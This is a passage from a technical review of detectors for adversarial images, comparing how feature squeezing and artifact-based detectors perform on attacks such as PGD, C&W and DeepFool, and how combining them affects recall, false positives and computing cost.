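| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.06 | no | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.20 | 0.65 | no | 1.05 |

The label flips back to "cat" in all three rows, but only the confident example triggers an alarm. No squeezer could trigger one in the last row, which has the lead that Rounds and colleagues used, because the score would be 1.05 even if the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 1.

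With more classes, detection depends on the probability r that the true class keeps during the attack. If squeezing restores the true label with full certainty, the score is 2(1 − r). A low-confidence attack can therefore be easy to catch, as long as the true class isn't a close runner-up. JSMA may be such an attack. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 was about 40%, yet squeezing caught 84% to 88% of its examples. JSMA selects pixels that lower the other classes' outputs, so r was probably small.

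Aldahdooh and colleagues' review comes close to a controlled test of this explanation. They used the same three squeezers on CIFAR-10 as Xu and colleagues did in 2017, at nearly the same false positive rate (5.07% and 4.93%). But their attacks were untargeted, and they set C&W's confidence to zero. Recall fell from at least 98% in the 2017 test to 56% on the L∞ version of C&W, and from 77% to 39% on DeepFool. The classifiers also differed, so not all of the drop is due to the attacks.

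The MNIST results support the same explanation. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of only 0.0029 there, and a low-confidence prediction can easily change by more than that. Aldahdooh and colleagues measured 98.4% recall on MNIST for the same zero-confidence attack.

In Chen and colleagues' test, squeezing did better on DDN than on C&W or EAD with both datasets, even though the model's predictions on DDN examples were among the least confident, which should have made DDN the hardest to detect. Low confidence explains why squeezing can fail on C&W, but it doesn't predict how well squeezing detects each faint attack relative to the others.

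### The two kinds respond to attack strength in opposite ways

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same attacks at several strengths. Three of the artifact-based ones are useful to compare with squeezing:

- NSS, short for natural scene statistics, summarises normalised pixel values in 18 numbers. A support vector machine, trained only on PGD examples, makes the decision.
- The density and dropout detector is the one from Feinman and colleagues.
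- NIC learns what each layer's activations normally look like, and how one layer's predictions relate to the next layer's. It trains only on clean pictures.

These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack and limit | NSS | Density and dropout | NIC | Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False positive rate* | *6.6%* | *0% to 9.3%* | *10.1%* | *5.1%* |
| PGD, L2 of 0.25 | 7.4% | 37.0% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
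| PGD, L2 of 0.5 | 13.7% | 55.0% | 97.2% | 45.4% |
| PGD, L∞ of 8/255 | 57.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 8.2% |
| PGD, L∞ of 16/255 | 93.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.2% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 87.6% | 35.0% | 43.6% | 29.3% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 99.9% | 33.2% | 58.5% | 35.3% |
| C&W, L∞ version | 27.5% | 21.1% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| DeepFool | 50.2% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 39.2% |
| JSMA | 47.1% | 59.0% | 51.6% | 78.2% |

The first four attacks are all PGD, in order of increasing strength. (An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, and 16/255 allows twice that.) On the weakest, NSS did hardly better than flagging pictures at random, while squeezing caught nearly three quarters. On the strongest, NSS caught 93% and squeezing caught almost none.

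A recall of 0.2% is far below squeezing's false positive rate, so strongly attacked pictures were flagged less often than ordinary ones. PGD has probably pushed them so far into the wrong class that smoothing hardly changes the model's prediction. Kalita and Singh's consistency score also did worse as PGD became stronger, though the drop was much smaller.

The same reversal appeared on two other colour datasets. On house numbers, NSS caught 0.4% of PGD examples with an L2 limit of 0.3125, while squeezing caught 59%. At an L∞ limit of 16/255, NSS caught 99.95% and squeezing 0.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, squeezing's recall fell from 52% at an L2 limit of 0.5 to 2% at an L∞ limit of 16/255, while NSS's recall rose from 21% to 84%. However, NSS's false positive rate of 22% on this dataset makes it impractical there.

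MNIST was again the exception. Squeezing caught 95% of PGD examples there even when each pixel could change by a quarter of the full range, because rounding to black and white removes changes of that size from most pixels.

NSS's failure on faint PGD attacks may come from its training set rather than from a limit of pixel statistics. The training examples had L∞ limits between about 0.03 and 0.5, so they included no faint attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues expect that adding other attacks to the training set would help a lot.

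NIC also makes the division between the families less clear. It nearly matched squeezing on the faintest PGD attack and did far better on the stronger ones, though it raised twice as many false alarms. An operator who could accept that rate would lose much less by leaving out squeezing with NIC than with NSS. Squeezing would still help, most clearly against JSMA.

These results make Chen and colleagues' 96% accuracy on PGD hard to explain. They limited perturbations to 0.03, almost exactly the 8/255 at which squeezing had a recall of 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on Tiny-ImageNet. Larger photographs might be easier to clean by smoothing. Or their version may have learned its threshold from adversarial examples and flagged answers that were unusually stable. They don't say how they set the threshold, so this is only a guess.

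### Is size really what defeats squeezing?

Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers missed FGSM and BIM because these attacks make larger changes than C&W. Their own measurements don't support this for BIM:

| CIFAR-10, 2017 | L∞ | L2 | Confidence | Recall of joint squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 95.3% | 55.0% |
| C&W, L∞ version, next class | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98.2% | 98.1% |
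| C&W, L∞ version, least likely class | 0.014 | 0.527 | 97.8% | 100% |

BIM's perturbations were smaller by both measures, and the model's predictions on BIM examples were slightly less confident, yet squeezing missed almost half of these examples. On ImageNet, the L2 sizes of BIM and next-class C&W perturbations were nearly equal (1.41 and 1.31), but recall was 64% for BIM and 98% for next-class C&W.

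One remaining difference is that BIM is untargeted, so it can settle on whichever wrong class the picture already resembles, such as "dog" for a cat. The classifier may still choose that class after some of the perturbation is removed. A targeted attack has to force the picture into a class that may have little in common with it, and the resulting label probably depends more on the exact perturbation.

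The least likely class should then be the easiest case for squeezing, even though it needs the largest perturbation. The results for 5-bit rounding alone fit this. Against the L∞ version of C&W, its recall on CIFAR-10 was 38% for the next class and 64% for the least likely one, and on ImageNet it was 69% and 96%. In the 2017 test, joint squeezing caught the three untargeted attacks (FGSM, BIM and DeepFool) least often on colour pictures.

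Perturbation size affects detection when the attack and its goal stay the same, as in the PGD series, but size alone is a poor guide to which of several different attacks squeezing will catch. Squeezing is likely to catch a smaller share of untargeted attacks than its overall recall in 2017 suggests.

### Do larger perturbations leave more artifacts?

For artifact-based detectors, the simplest rule would be that larger perturbations leave more to detect. The best evidence for this is an extreme case, in which Rounds and colleagues ran DeepFool on ResNet-50. The average colour value changed by only 0.024 of a level, equivalent to changing one value in 42 by a single level. The probe's recall was no better than its false positive rate, so it did no better than chance. Rounds and colleagues considered the link with perturbation size "unlikely to be a coincidence".

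The size of DeepFool's perturbations also depended on the network, averaging 0.054 of a level on VGG16 and 0.349 on a version of VGG16 restricted to ten ImageNet classes. A network with fewer classes has fewer boundaries near each picture, so the attack has to change the picture more. DeepFool may therefore be easier to detect on a ten-class dataset than on full ImageNet.

The rule works less well once the changes are large enough to notice. These are the three attacks on Xception:

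| Attack | Average change per colour value | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.959 levels | 98% |
| C&W | 1.594 levels | 58% |
| DeepFool | 0.100 levels | 40% |

Recall must depend on where an attack's changes are and what pattern they form, as well as on their size. C&W's changes were only 19% smaller than FGSM's, but recall was 40 percentage points lower. DeepFool's changes were 94% smaller than C&W's, but recall fell by only another 18 points. FGSM shifts nearly every value by the same amount, while C&W's changes follow the edges of objects, as Krakover and colleagues found.

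Two other attacks in Aldahdooh and colleagues' review show how a large change can escape pixel statistics:

- NSS caught 47% of JSMA examples on CIFAR-10 and almost none on MNIST, where squeezing caught 99.9%. The 18 statistics describe the whole picture, so a few extreme pixels may hardly affect them.
- The Square attack could change colour values by at least 32/255, twice the limit of the strongest PGD attack in the table. NSS caught 1.5% of its examples on CIFAR-10. This attack shifts whole blocks of pixels together, which leaves most differences between neighbouring pixels as they were. (Squeezing did poorly too, at 18%.)

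In 2019, Ling and colleagues concluded from tests on DEEPSEC, a platform on which they re-implemented many attacks and defences, that larger perturbations aren't necessarily easier to detect. That conclusion appears to be right, but DEEPSEC's results are weak support for it. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) found errors in all four of the attack implementations it examined. For example, DEEPSEC's version of FGSM fooled an MNIST network 30% of the time, while Carlini's fooled it 66% of the time.

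Some of DEEPSEC's perturbations were also too large to be meaningful. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into solid grey, and DEEPSEC went up to 0.6. In one test, an attack succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, which can't happen if the attack works properly, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does. Carlini recommends disregarding three of DEEPSEC's main results tables except as evidence about whether attacks transfer between models. The JSMA and Square results are better reasons to doubt the simple rule than DEEPSEC's results are.

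### Attacks made on another network

An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can train a similar network, attack that one, and hope that the adversarial examples also fool the original. Aldahdooh and colleagues repeated their tests this way. In each cell of this table, the first figure is recall on direct attacks and the second is recall on transferred ones, again for CIFAR-10:

| PGD limit | NSS | Density and dropout | Squeezing |
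|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 0.25 | 7.4% → 4.9% | 37.0% → 59.1% | 73.6% → 52.2% |
| L2 of 0.5 | 13.7% → 9.8% | 55.0% → 11.3% | 45.4% → 61.0% |
| L∞ of 8/255 | 57.1% → 51.4% | 92.3% → 1.9% | 8.2% → 46.4% |
| L∞ of 16/255 | 93.2% → 91.2% | 99.9% → 0.3% | 0.2% → 15.0% |

NSS changed very little, as expected from a detector that reads only the pixels. The density and dropout detector went from catching nearly every strong attack to catching almost none. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain that the transferred pictures have high density and low uncertainty, so they look ordinary to this detector. The detector's false positive rates were the same in both tests, which suggests it was still applying what it learned from direct attacks.

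Squeezing did better on every attack except the faintest. A transferred perturbation doesn't exploit the exact weights of the original network, so it probably doesn't push the picture as deep into the wrong class, and smoothing can then restore the correct answer.

Squeezing's results on transferred attacks also rise and then fall as the attack gets stronger, from 52% to 61%, then to 46% and 15%. Both of its weaknesses could contribute to this, since faint attacks leave low-confidence predictions that can't produce a high score, and strong ones leave predictions that squeezing can't change. If so, squeezing works best on attacks of medium strength, and the best range depends on how much the attacker knows about the classifier.

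Some attackers only send pictures to the classifier and observe its outputs. HopSkipJump, one such attack, searches along the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, squeezing caught 84% of its examples and NSS caught 21%. This is a little surprising, because pictures near a boundary should have uncertain predictions. On Tiny-ImageNet, squeezing caught only 49%.

Another attack rotates and shifts the picture without adding any noise, so there is none for squeezing to remove or for NSS to find in the pixels. Squeezing caught 22% of these examples on CIFAR-10 and NSS caught 32%. LID, which measures how a picture's activations are spaced relative to those of its neighbours, caught 94% at a false positive rate of 5.3%, but it had trained on the same attack.

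### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) lists results by attack for the Mahalanobis detector, which reads activations, and for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector scores 99.9% on FGSM, 83.4% on DeepFool and 87.3% on C&W. Feature squeezing scores 20.8%, 77.4% and 98.1% on the same attacks. This looks like new support for the idea that the two kinds have opposite strengths.

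Most of this evidence is old, however. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas seem to have collected their figures from earlier papers, which used different networks and possibly different measures. Their squeezing figures for CIFAR-10 are identical to Xu and colleagues' from 2017, and a dash in their table means a result "has not been reported".

Two of the squeezing entries also look like mistakes. The table lists 99.6% for FGSM on ImageNet, where Xu and colleagues measured 43.4%. It also lists 20.8% for FGSM on CIFAR-100, which they didn't test, and that number is the same as the CIFAR-10 figure.

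Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas' detector combines features of both kinds. It runs the picture through one network and a JPEG2000-compressed copy through a second network trained on compressed pictures. It then compares how closely each network's last hidden layer matches the patterns for each class. They report detection rates of at least 97% on three datasets against seven attacks, including FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. They chose the threshold so that every clean picture would pass, but they don't report false positives on a separate set of clean pictures, so the real false positive rate could be higher than zero.

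*KoALA* (2025) reports new tests of feature squeezing and MagNet on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 2/255. Feature squeezing had low detection rates on FGSM and C&W, and MagNet had a low rate on PGD. The C&W result is another sign that the near-perfect recall Xu and colleagues reported in 2017 depended on how they set up the attack.

In their 2025 comparison, Yang and colleagues found that an attack's origin can affect how well image features detect it. All their versions of FeatureLens detected PGD and C&W well, but DAmageNet was harder to detect, which they attribute to its more natural-looking perturbations. They didn't include squeezing in the comparison.

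## How are the two kinds combined, and what is gained?

Because pixel statistics catch strong PGD attacks and squeezing catches faint ones, an operator might want to run both. That produces two suspicion scores for each picture, and the operator needs a rule for turning them into one decision. There are five common ones:

- Flag the picture if either detector flags it (the OR rule).
- Flag it only if both do (the AND rule).
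- Add the two scores and compare the sum with a single threshold.
- Train a classifier that takes the scores as its input.
- Run the cheaper detector first, and run the other only on some of the pictures.

### How much can a second detector add?

Suppose two detectors have recalls r₁ and r₂ on the same attack. Under the OR rule, their joint recall r must satisfy

max(r₁, r₂) ≤ r ≤ min(1, r₁ + r₂)

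The joint recall is lowest when the stronger detector catches everything the weaker one does. It is highest when the two catch as few of the same examples as possible. If their misses are independent, the joint recall is r = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the recalls of the individual detectors.

False positives follow the same formula, so two detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary pictures will together flag between 5% and 10% of them. Here overlap helps the operator, because a grainy photograph that sets off both detectors counts as only one false alarm.

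As an invented example, take detectors A and B, which each have a false positive rate of 5% and are good at catching different attacks:

| | A alone | B alone | Either, full overlap | Either, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on attack 1 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Recall on attack 2 | 50% | 95% | 95% | 97.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

Overlap between the detectors' misses makes little difference here, because one detector is already strong on each attack. It matters more when both detectors are mediocre. If each has a recall of 50%, their joint recall could be anything from 50% to 100%.

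The AND rule works poorly for these detectors. If the detectors' errors were independent, it would catch 18% of attack 1 and 47.5% of attack 2, though its false positive rate would be only 0.25%.

The table's comparison is unfair to the single detectors if the pair raises more false alarms. To bring the pair's false alarm rate back to 5%, the operator has to tighten both thresholds. If the detectors' false alarms are independent, each detector can flag 2.53% of ordinary pictures, since 1 − (1 − 0.0253)² is about 0.05.

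How much recall this costs depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the scores of ordinary pictures and of each attack follow bell curves of equal width. A's recalls then fall from 90% and 50% to 83% and 38%, and B's from 20% and 95% to 12% and 91%. These are the results at a total false positive rate of 5%:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | 50% |
| B alone | 20% | 95% |
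| Either, misses overlap fully | 83% | 91% |
| Either, misses independent | 86% | 94% |

On each attack, the pair does slightly worse than the better detector and much better than the other. If the misses are independent, detector A alone would catch more than the pair only if attack 1 made up over 91% of all attacks. An operator should therefore use both detectors unless they are almost certain which attack to expect.

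*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* shows the same trade-off in a real test from 2019. Its detector flags an ImageNet photograph if any of three measurements is too high: the change under random noise, the number of gradient steps to a chosen class, or the number of steps to any other class. The test used six versions of an adaptive attack and a total false positive rate of 20%. Across the six versions, the lowest recalls for the three measurements used alone were 6.6%, 20.5% and 0.1%, while the combined detector's lowest recall was 49.0%. On one version of PGD, however, the noise measurement alone caught 58.5% and the combined detector caught 49.4%.

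The measurements work well together because they detect adversarial pictures in different positions. Noise usually changes the label of a picture just across a class boundary, while a picture deep inside the wrong class takes many steps to move out of it.

The paper's results are better against static attackers. With changes of at most 0.03 and a 5% false positive rate, the combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of C&W examples, compared with 66.9% and 30.4% for feature squeezing. But the noise measurement alone could separate such attacks from ordinary photographs, so most of this gain probably doesn't come from the combination.

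### Pixel statistics with squeezing

The CIFAR-10 results in the previous section can be used to calculate limits for combining NSS, which uses pixel statistics, with feature squeezing, although that pair was not tested there. Under the OR rule, the pair's false positive rate would be between 6.6% and 11.6%.

| Attack | NSS | Squeezing | Either, at least | Either, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 of 0.25 | 7.4% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 81.0% |
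| PGD, L2 of 0.5 | 13.7% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, L∞ of 8/255 | 57.1% | 8.2% | 57.1% | 65.3% |
| PGD, L∞ of 16/255 | 93.2% | 0.2% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 87.6% | 29.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| C&W, L∞ version | 27.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 50.2% | 39.2% | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| JSMA | 47.1% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 100% |
| Square | 1.5% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 19.3% |

On the first eight attacks, the pair's lowest recall is at least 45.4%, compared with 7.4% for NSS and 0.2% for squeezing. This large improvement doesn't depend on any assumption about overlap. Tightening the thresholds to keep the pair's false positive rate at 5% would reduce it, but the published figures don't show by how much.

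The Square attack shows the limit of combining. Both detectors miss most of its examples, so the pair can't catch more than 19.3%.

A better single detector could also make the pair unnecessary. NIC, which checks each layer's activations, had a false positive rate of 10.1%, which is within the pair's possible range. Its lowest recall on these nine attacks was 43.6%, more than twice the highest recall the pair could achieve on Square. But the pair would be better than NIC on FGSM and JSMA.

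### Adding an image score and a confidence score

In 2021, Chen and colleagues built PACA ("pixel artifacts and confidence artifacts"), a detector that combines two networks of the same design. The image stream takes the picture as input and produces a score z_I. The gradient stream takes the absolute values of the gradient that Chen and colleagues call a confidence artifact, and produces a score z_G. PACA uses the sum z_I + z_G to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

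The networks' design comes from steganalysis. Their early layers avoid average pooling, which would smooth away faint noise. Shortcut connections carry the noise past layers that might weaken it. Near the end, covariance pooling records how features vary together instead of only their averages.

PACA's gradient stream measures confidence. PACA never simplifies the image or compares two model outputs, so its results don't show what squeezing would add to an artifact-based detector.

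Chen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of PACA and measured its accuracy on ImageNet against a static attacker:

| Version | DDN | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACA | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Without the image stream | 91.1% | 68.5% |
| Without the gradient stream | 76.2% | 92.2% |
| With average pooling instead of covariance pooling | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| Without shortcut connections | 89.0% | 66.4% |
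| A small network reading only the raw class scores | 75.8% | 60.6% |

The streams complement each other. The gradient stream provides nearly all of the detection performance on DDN, whose examples have faint perturbations and low confidence, while the image stream provides most of it on C&W. As in the invented example, the main benefit is that one detector covers both attacks. Full PACA gained only 0.4 percentage points over the better stream alone on DDN and 3.9 on C&W, although the gain on C&W halved the share of errors.

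Combining streams explains only part of PACA's lead over SRM, which scored 65.6% on DDN and 87.2% on C&W. The image stream alone, which learns to detect pixel artifacts, beat SRM by 10.6 points on DDN and 4.9 points on C&W. That is about 40% of PACA's improvement on DDN and more than half of it on C&W.

The network's design mattered as much as the number of sources. Removing the shortcut connections reduced accuracy on C&W attacks slightly more than removing the image stream.

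Across all five attacks, PACA's accuracy was between 89.2% and 99.3% on ImageNet and between 90.7% and 99.3% on Caltech-256. EAD was the hardest attack to detect on both datasets. PACA had the highest accuracy on every attack except PGD, where it scored 99.3% on both datasets, while SRM scored 99.7% on ImageNet and squeezing scored 100% on Caltech-256.

Versions of PACA trained on SF or EAD detected the other attacks well on both datasets, and Chen and colleagues report a similar ability for versions trained on DDN or C&W. They note that SF and EAD both limit the sum of absolute changes, while DDN and C&W both limit the L2 distance. They don't list the version trained on PGD among the successes. This may be because PGD examples are so noisy, and misclassified with such high confidence, that a detector can catch them without learning subtler signs.

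Adding scores is harder when the detectors were built separately. A squeezing score runs from 0 to 2, while the logarithm of a density can be in the hundreds and would dominate the sum. One can instead replace each score with the share of ordinary pictures that score lower. In PACA, the streams are parts of one network, so training can adjust their scales.

Adding the scores also allows one detector to cancel another's alarm. Squeezing flags the strongest PGD examples less often than ordinary pictures, so adding its score to the NSS score would make many of those examples look less suspicious. Under the OR rule, a low squeezing score can't cancel an alarm from NSS.

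### Training a classifier on the scores

*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) uses logistic regression to weight each score. Its detector, ENAD, combines three methods that all use the classifier's activations, so it too includes no squeezing.

For activations h and the average μ of the nearest class, the Mahalanobis method computes:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how ordinary activations spread, so a shift adds more to the distance in directions where they vary little. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.

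LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, looks at the distances r₁ to r_k from the picture's activations to those of its k nearest normal neighbours:

LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k))

LID is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 7.1 for three neighbours at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. A high value means that the neighbours are all about equally far away, which is more typical of adversarial examples.

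The third method is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ordinary activations and flags anything outside it. Craighero and colleagues first rescale the activations so that they spread equally in every direction. In one setting, this rescaling raised the method's AUROC from 82.6% to 90.2%.

Each method produces a score for every layer it reads. With four layers of the network DenseNet, logistic regression receives 12 scores.

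Before combining the methods, Craighero and colleagues counted, for each pair, how many adversarial examples both methods caught, only one caught, and neither caught. Most often both methods caught the example, but many examples were caught by only one. For LID and the support vector machine, tested on C&W attacks against a ResNet that classifies house numbers, one method alone caught 4,168 examples and the other alone caught 7,680.

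The methods are less complementary than those counts suggest. In the same setting, the AUROC was 88.2% for LID, 93.3% for the support vector machine and 94.6% for the two together. This may be partly because the counts depend on each method's cut-off. A looser cut-off catches more adversarial examples and raises more false alarms, but it doesn't change the AUROC.

The full test had 24 settings, made up of two networks, three datasets and four attacks. ENAD had the best AUROC in 22 of them, including one tie. Its average lead over the best single method, worked out from the published scores, varied a lot by attack:

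| Attack | Average lead in AUROC | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 points | 0.1 |
| BIM | 0.6 points | 2.3 |
| DeepFool | 2.0 points | 4.1 |
| C&W | 1.6 points | 3.2 |

There was almost no room for improvement on FGSM, because at least one method already scored 99.6% or more in every setting. The leads on DeepFool and C&W are useful, but smaller than a reader might expect from "22 of 24". The practical benefit may be larger than these leads, since the best single method differed across settings and an operator might not know which to choose.

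The evidence is mixed on whether combining dissimilar methods helps more than combining similar ones. The support vector machine and the Mahalanobis method gave the most similar scores, probably because both rescale the activations. On DeepFool with CIFAR-10 and DenseNet, combining these two added 1.8 points to the better one, while combining the support vector machine with LID added 3.8. With ResNet, both pairs gained about 0.9 points.

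### When the trained combination fails

In all 24 settings, the tuning and the final regression used examples of the attack in the test. Craighero and colleagues then fitted everything on FGSM and tested it on the other attacks. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny pictures, and DenseNet:

| Fitted on | Tested on | LID | Mahalanobis | Support vector machine | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
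| BIM | BIM | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| FGSM | BIM | 31.5% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 60.3% |
| FGSM | DeepFool | 70.3% | 76.8% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| FGSM | C&W | 72.6% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 84.7% |

On BIM, ENAD fell to 60.3%, even though two of its three members still worked well. The likely cause is the third, LID, which probably received a large weight because its AUROC on FGSM was 99.3%. On BIM, LID tended to score adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary pictures, and this outweighed the other two members' scores.

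A bad member doesn't always spoil the combination. LID also did worse than guessing on BIM with ResNet on the same dataset, at 46.1%, yet ENAD scored 96.7%, higher than any of its members. The outcome depends on the weights, and the operator can't check those against an attack nobody has seen.

In the 18 settings with an unfamiliar attack, ENAD came first in seven, the support vector machine in nine and the Mahalanobis method in two. So the trained combination was usually the best choice for familiar attacks but not for new ones. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights for unknown attacks may be infeasible, and suggest trying averages or votes.

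The OR rule avoids this particular failure. If the operator sets each detector's threshold on ordinary pictures, the pair or trio catches everything that its best member catches at that threshold, however misleading the other scores are. The drawback is that each detector needs a stricter threshold.

### Choosing the combination for the worst attack

A different approach chooses the weights that make the worst result as good as possible. This is called a minimax rule because it minimises the maximum loss.

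Suppose the operator runs only one of detectors A and B from the invented example on each picture, picking A with probability w. Recall is then 0.90w + 0.20(1 − w) on attack 1 and 0.50w + 0.95(1 − w) on attack 2. The two are equal when w is about 0.65, which gives a recall of 66% on both attacks. A alone would have a recall of 50% on attack 2, and B alone would have 20% on attack 1. The false positive rate stays at 5% without changing the thresholds, and each picture needs only one detector.

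*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) applies the minimax idea to the probabilities that several ready-made detectors output, instead of picking one detector at random. The "multi-armed" attacks are the simultaneous ones from *MEAD*. The combination consistently outperformed the individual detectors against these attacks on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. An operator can also add another detector later.

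Combining detectors can help more under the strict score in *MEAD*, which requires a detector to catch every successful version of a picture, because a detector with one serious weakness does badly on this score. If an attacker uses both attack 1 and attack 2 on each picture, and detection of one version is independent of detection of the other, A would catch both versions of 45% of pictures and B would catch both versions of 19%. Combined under the OR rule at the same total false positive rate of 5%, A and B would catch both versions of 81%, if their misses are also independent.

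*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) continues this work by deriving the combination of detectors that minimises the highest risk over the attacker's options. It applies this combination to simple detectors that do poorly alone against multi-armed attacks. The method is "zero-shot" because it needs no examples of the attacks to fit the combination. The combined detector performed about as well as the best existing method, and in many cases better.

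The platform *DEEPSEC* reported a less favourable result in 2019. An ensemble of defences did not improve overall defensive capability, but it did raise the lower bound set by the individual defences. This finding is about defences in general, most of which try to make the classifier answer correctly instead of flagging the input. Combining such defences can fail for reasons that don't apply to combining detectors' alarms with an OR rule.

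The result also deserves little weight because Carlini found errors in DEEPSEC's implementations. The pattern is still plausible. In the invented example, the pair did slightly worse on each attack than the better detector, but combining the two raised the lowest recall from 50% to at least 83%.

### What does running both cost?

The number of classifier runs is a convenient measure of cost, because the classifier is usually the largest network involved. This is what each detector needs for one picture, including the run that produces the label:

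| Detector | Classifier runs | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| SRM or NSS | 1 | Pixel statistics and a small classifier |
| Probes or the Mahalanobis method | 1 | Reading the activations of that run |
| PACA | 1, plus one gradient | Two further networks |
| Feature squeezing with three squeezers | 4 | Three image filters |
| Density and dropout | About 51 | Comparison with training activations |

(The basic Mahalanobis method needs only one run. The version in ENAD also computes gradients and adjusts the picture slightly before scoring it, which adds work.)

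The extra computation needed to combine the two kinds depends on which one the operator already uses. An operator with three squeezers can add an activation reader without running the classifier again, because the reader can use the run on the original picture. Adding three squeezers to an activation reader increases the number of classifier runs from one to four. Running the four versions of the picture in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation.

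For ENAD, Craighero and colleagues put the running time at roughly the sum of its three members' times, with the support vector machine taking the largest share. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* gives times for its own three measurements on ImageNet:

| Measurement | Ordinary photograph | PGD example | C&W example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change under noise | 0.07 s | 0.09 s | 0.11 s |
| Steps to a chosen class | 0.40 s | 1.06 s | 3.46 s |
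| Steps to any other class | 4.51 s | 0.14 s | 0.24 s |

Checking an ordinary photograph takes about 5 seconds, and the last of the three measurements accounts for 90% of that time. That measurement was also the least useful in the test against adaptive attackers described earlier. The method still includes it because it is needed against untargeted attacks.

Running the cheap detector first can reduce these costs, but the saving depends on which pictures skip the second detector:

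- If the cheap detector's alarm is final, the decisions are the same as under the OR rule. Only flagged pictures skip the squeezers. With a 5% false positive rate, 95% of ordinary pictures still need all four runs, so the average falls only from 4 to 3.85.
- If a picture goes to the squeezers only after the cheap detector has flagged it, the decisions are the same as under the AND rule. With a loose first threshold that flags 20% of ordinary pictures, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 runs.

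The second arrangement takes much less computation, but its recall can't exceed that of the first-stage detector. This makes NSS a poor choice for the first stage. At its usual threshold, it would miss 93% of the faintest PGD examples, which squeezing is good at catching. A looser threshold would help only a little, since NSS barely distinguishes those examples from ordinary pictures.

An operator could also set two thresholds on the faster detector's score, rejecting inputs that score very high, accepting those that score very low, and running the squeezers only on the rest. This works only if the attacks that the faster detector can't detect get intermediate scores, because any that score very low are accepted without being squeezed.

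### Combinations from 2025 and 2026

Recent combinations mostly join several readings of the same network. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) combines detectors on up to three layers of a vision-language model: an early vision layer, a later one, and the projection that passes visual information to the language model. These are the results on medical images when the attack in the test was new to the detector:

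| Layers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Early and later vision layers | 98.7% | 79% |
| Early vision layer and projection | 96.7% | 90% |
| Later vision layer and projection | 97.7% | 88% |
| All three | 97.8% | 90% |

If half of the test pictures were clean, the false positive rate was about 1% for the two vision layers, 3% for the early layer with the projection, and 2% for all three. Part of the rise in recall from 79% to 90% therefore comes from accepting more false positives. Adding the third layer kept recall at 90% and removed about a third of the false positives.

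VoteAlign, published by Wan and Yang in November 2026, uses an AND rule. It puts several scores on a common scale and averages them, but raises an alarm only if a support vector machine confirms it. This suits a detector that needs very low false positive rates, and its ImageNet results show that recall can stay high, at least for attacks related to the PGD examples in its training. Unlike squeezing, VoteAlign needs only one encoding of each picture.

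Other researchers combine the two kinds of evidence in a single score. BEYOND, a 2024 detector that Yun and colleagues describe, alters the picture in several ways and measures how stable the picture's features are in a large separate network. Defend-CLIP, which Wan and Yang mention, compares how far features drift at different levels of noise. Like squeezing, both make several versions of the picture, but they use the network's internal features instead of its answers.

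Kalita and Singh's 2026 results suggest that this can work better than comparing answers, at least against PGD. An operator who already runs the classifier on squeezed copies could save the activations from those runs with little extra work.

None of these studies runs a conventional artifact-based detector alongside feature squeezing and measures their combined recall. Feinman and colleagues came close by pairing density with disagreement under dropout, but dropout isn't a squeezer. Craighero and colleagues said in 2021 that they were working on extending ENAD with detectors that read the classifier's output.

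*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) reported most of the data needed to evaluate a combination of two detectors. On CIFAR-10, with each detector set to a 10% false positive rate, feature squeezing caught 89.2% of static attacks and a version of Feinman and colleagues' detector caught 58.7%. Flagging every picture that either detector flagged would have caught between 89.2% and 100% of the attacks, with false alarms on 10% to 20% of ordinary pictures. Recording which pictures each detector flagged would be enough to narrow those ranges.

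## Does running both help against an attacker who knows both?

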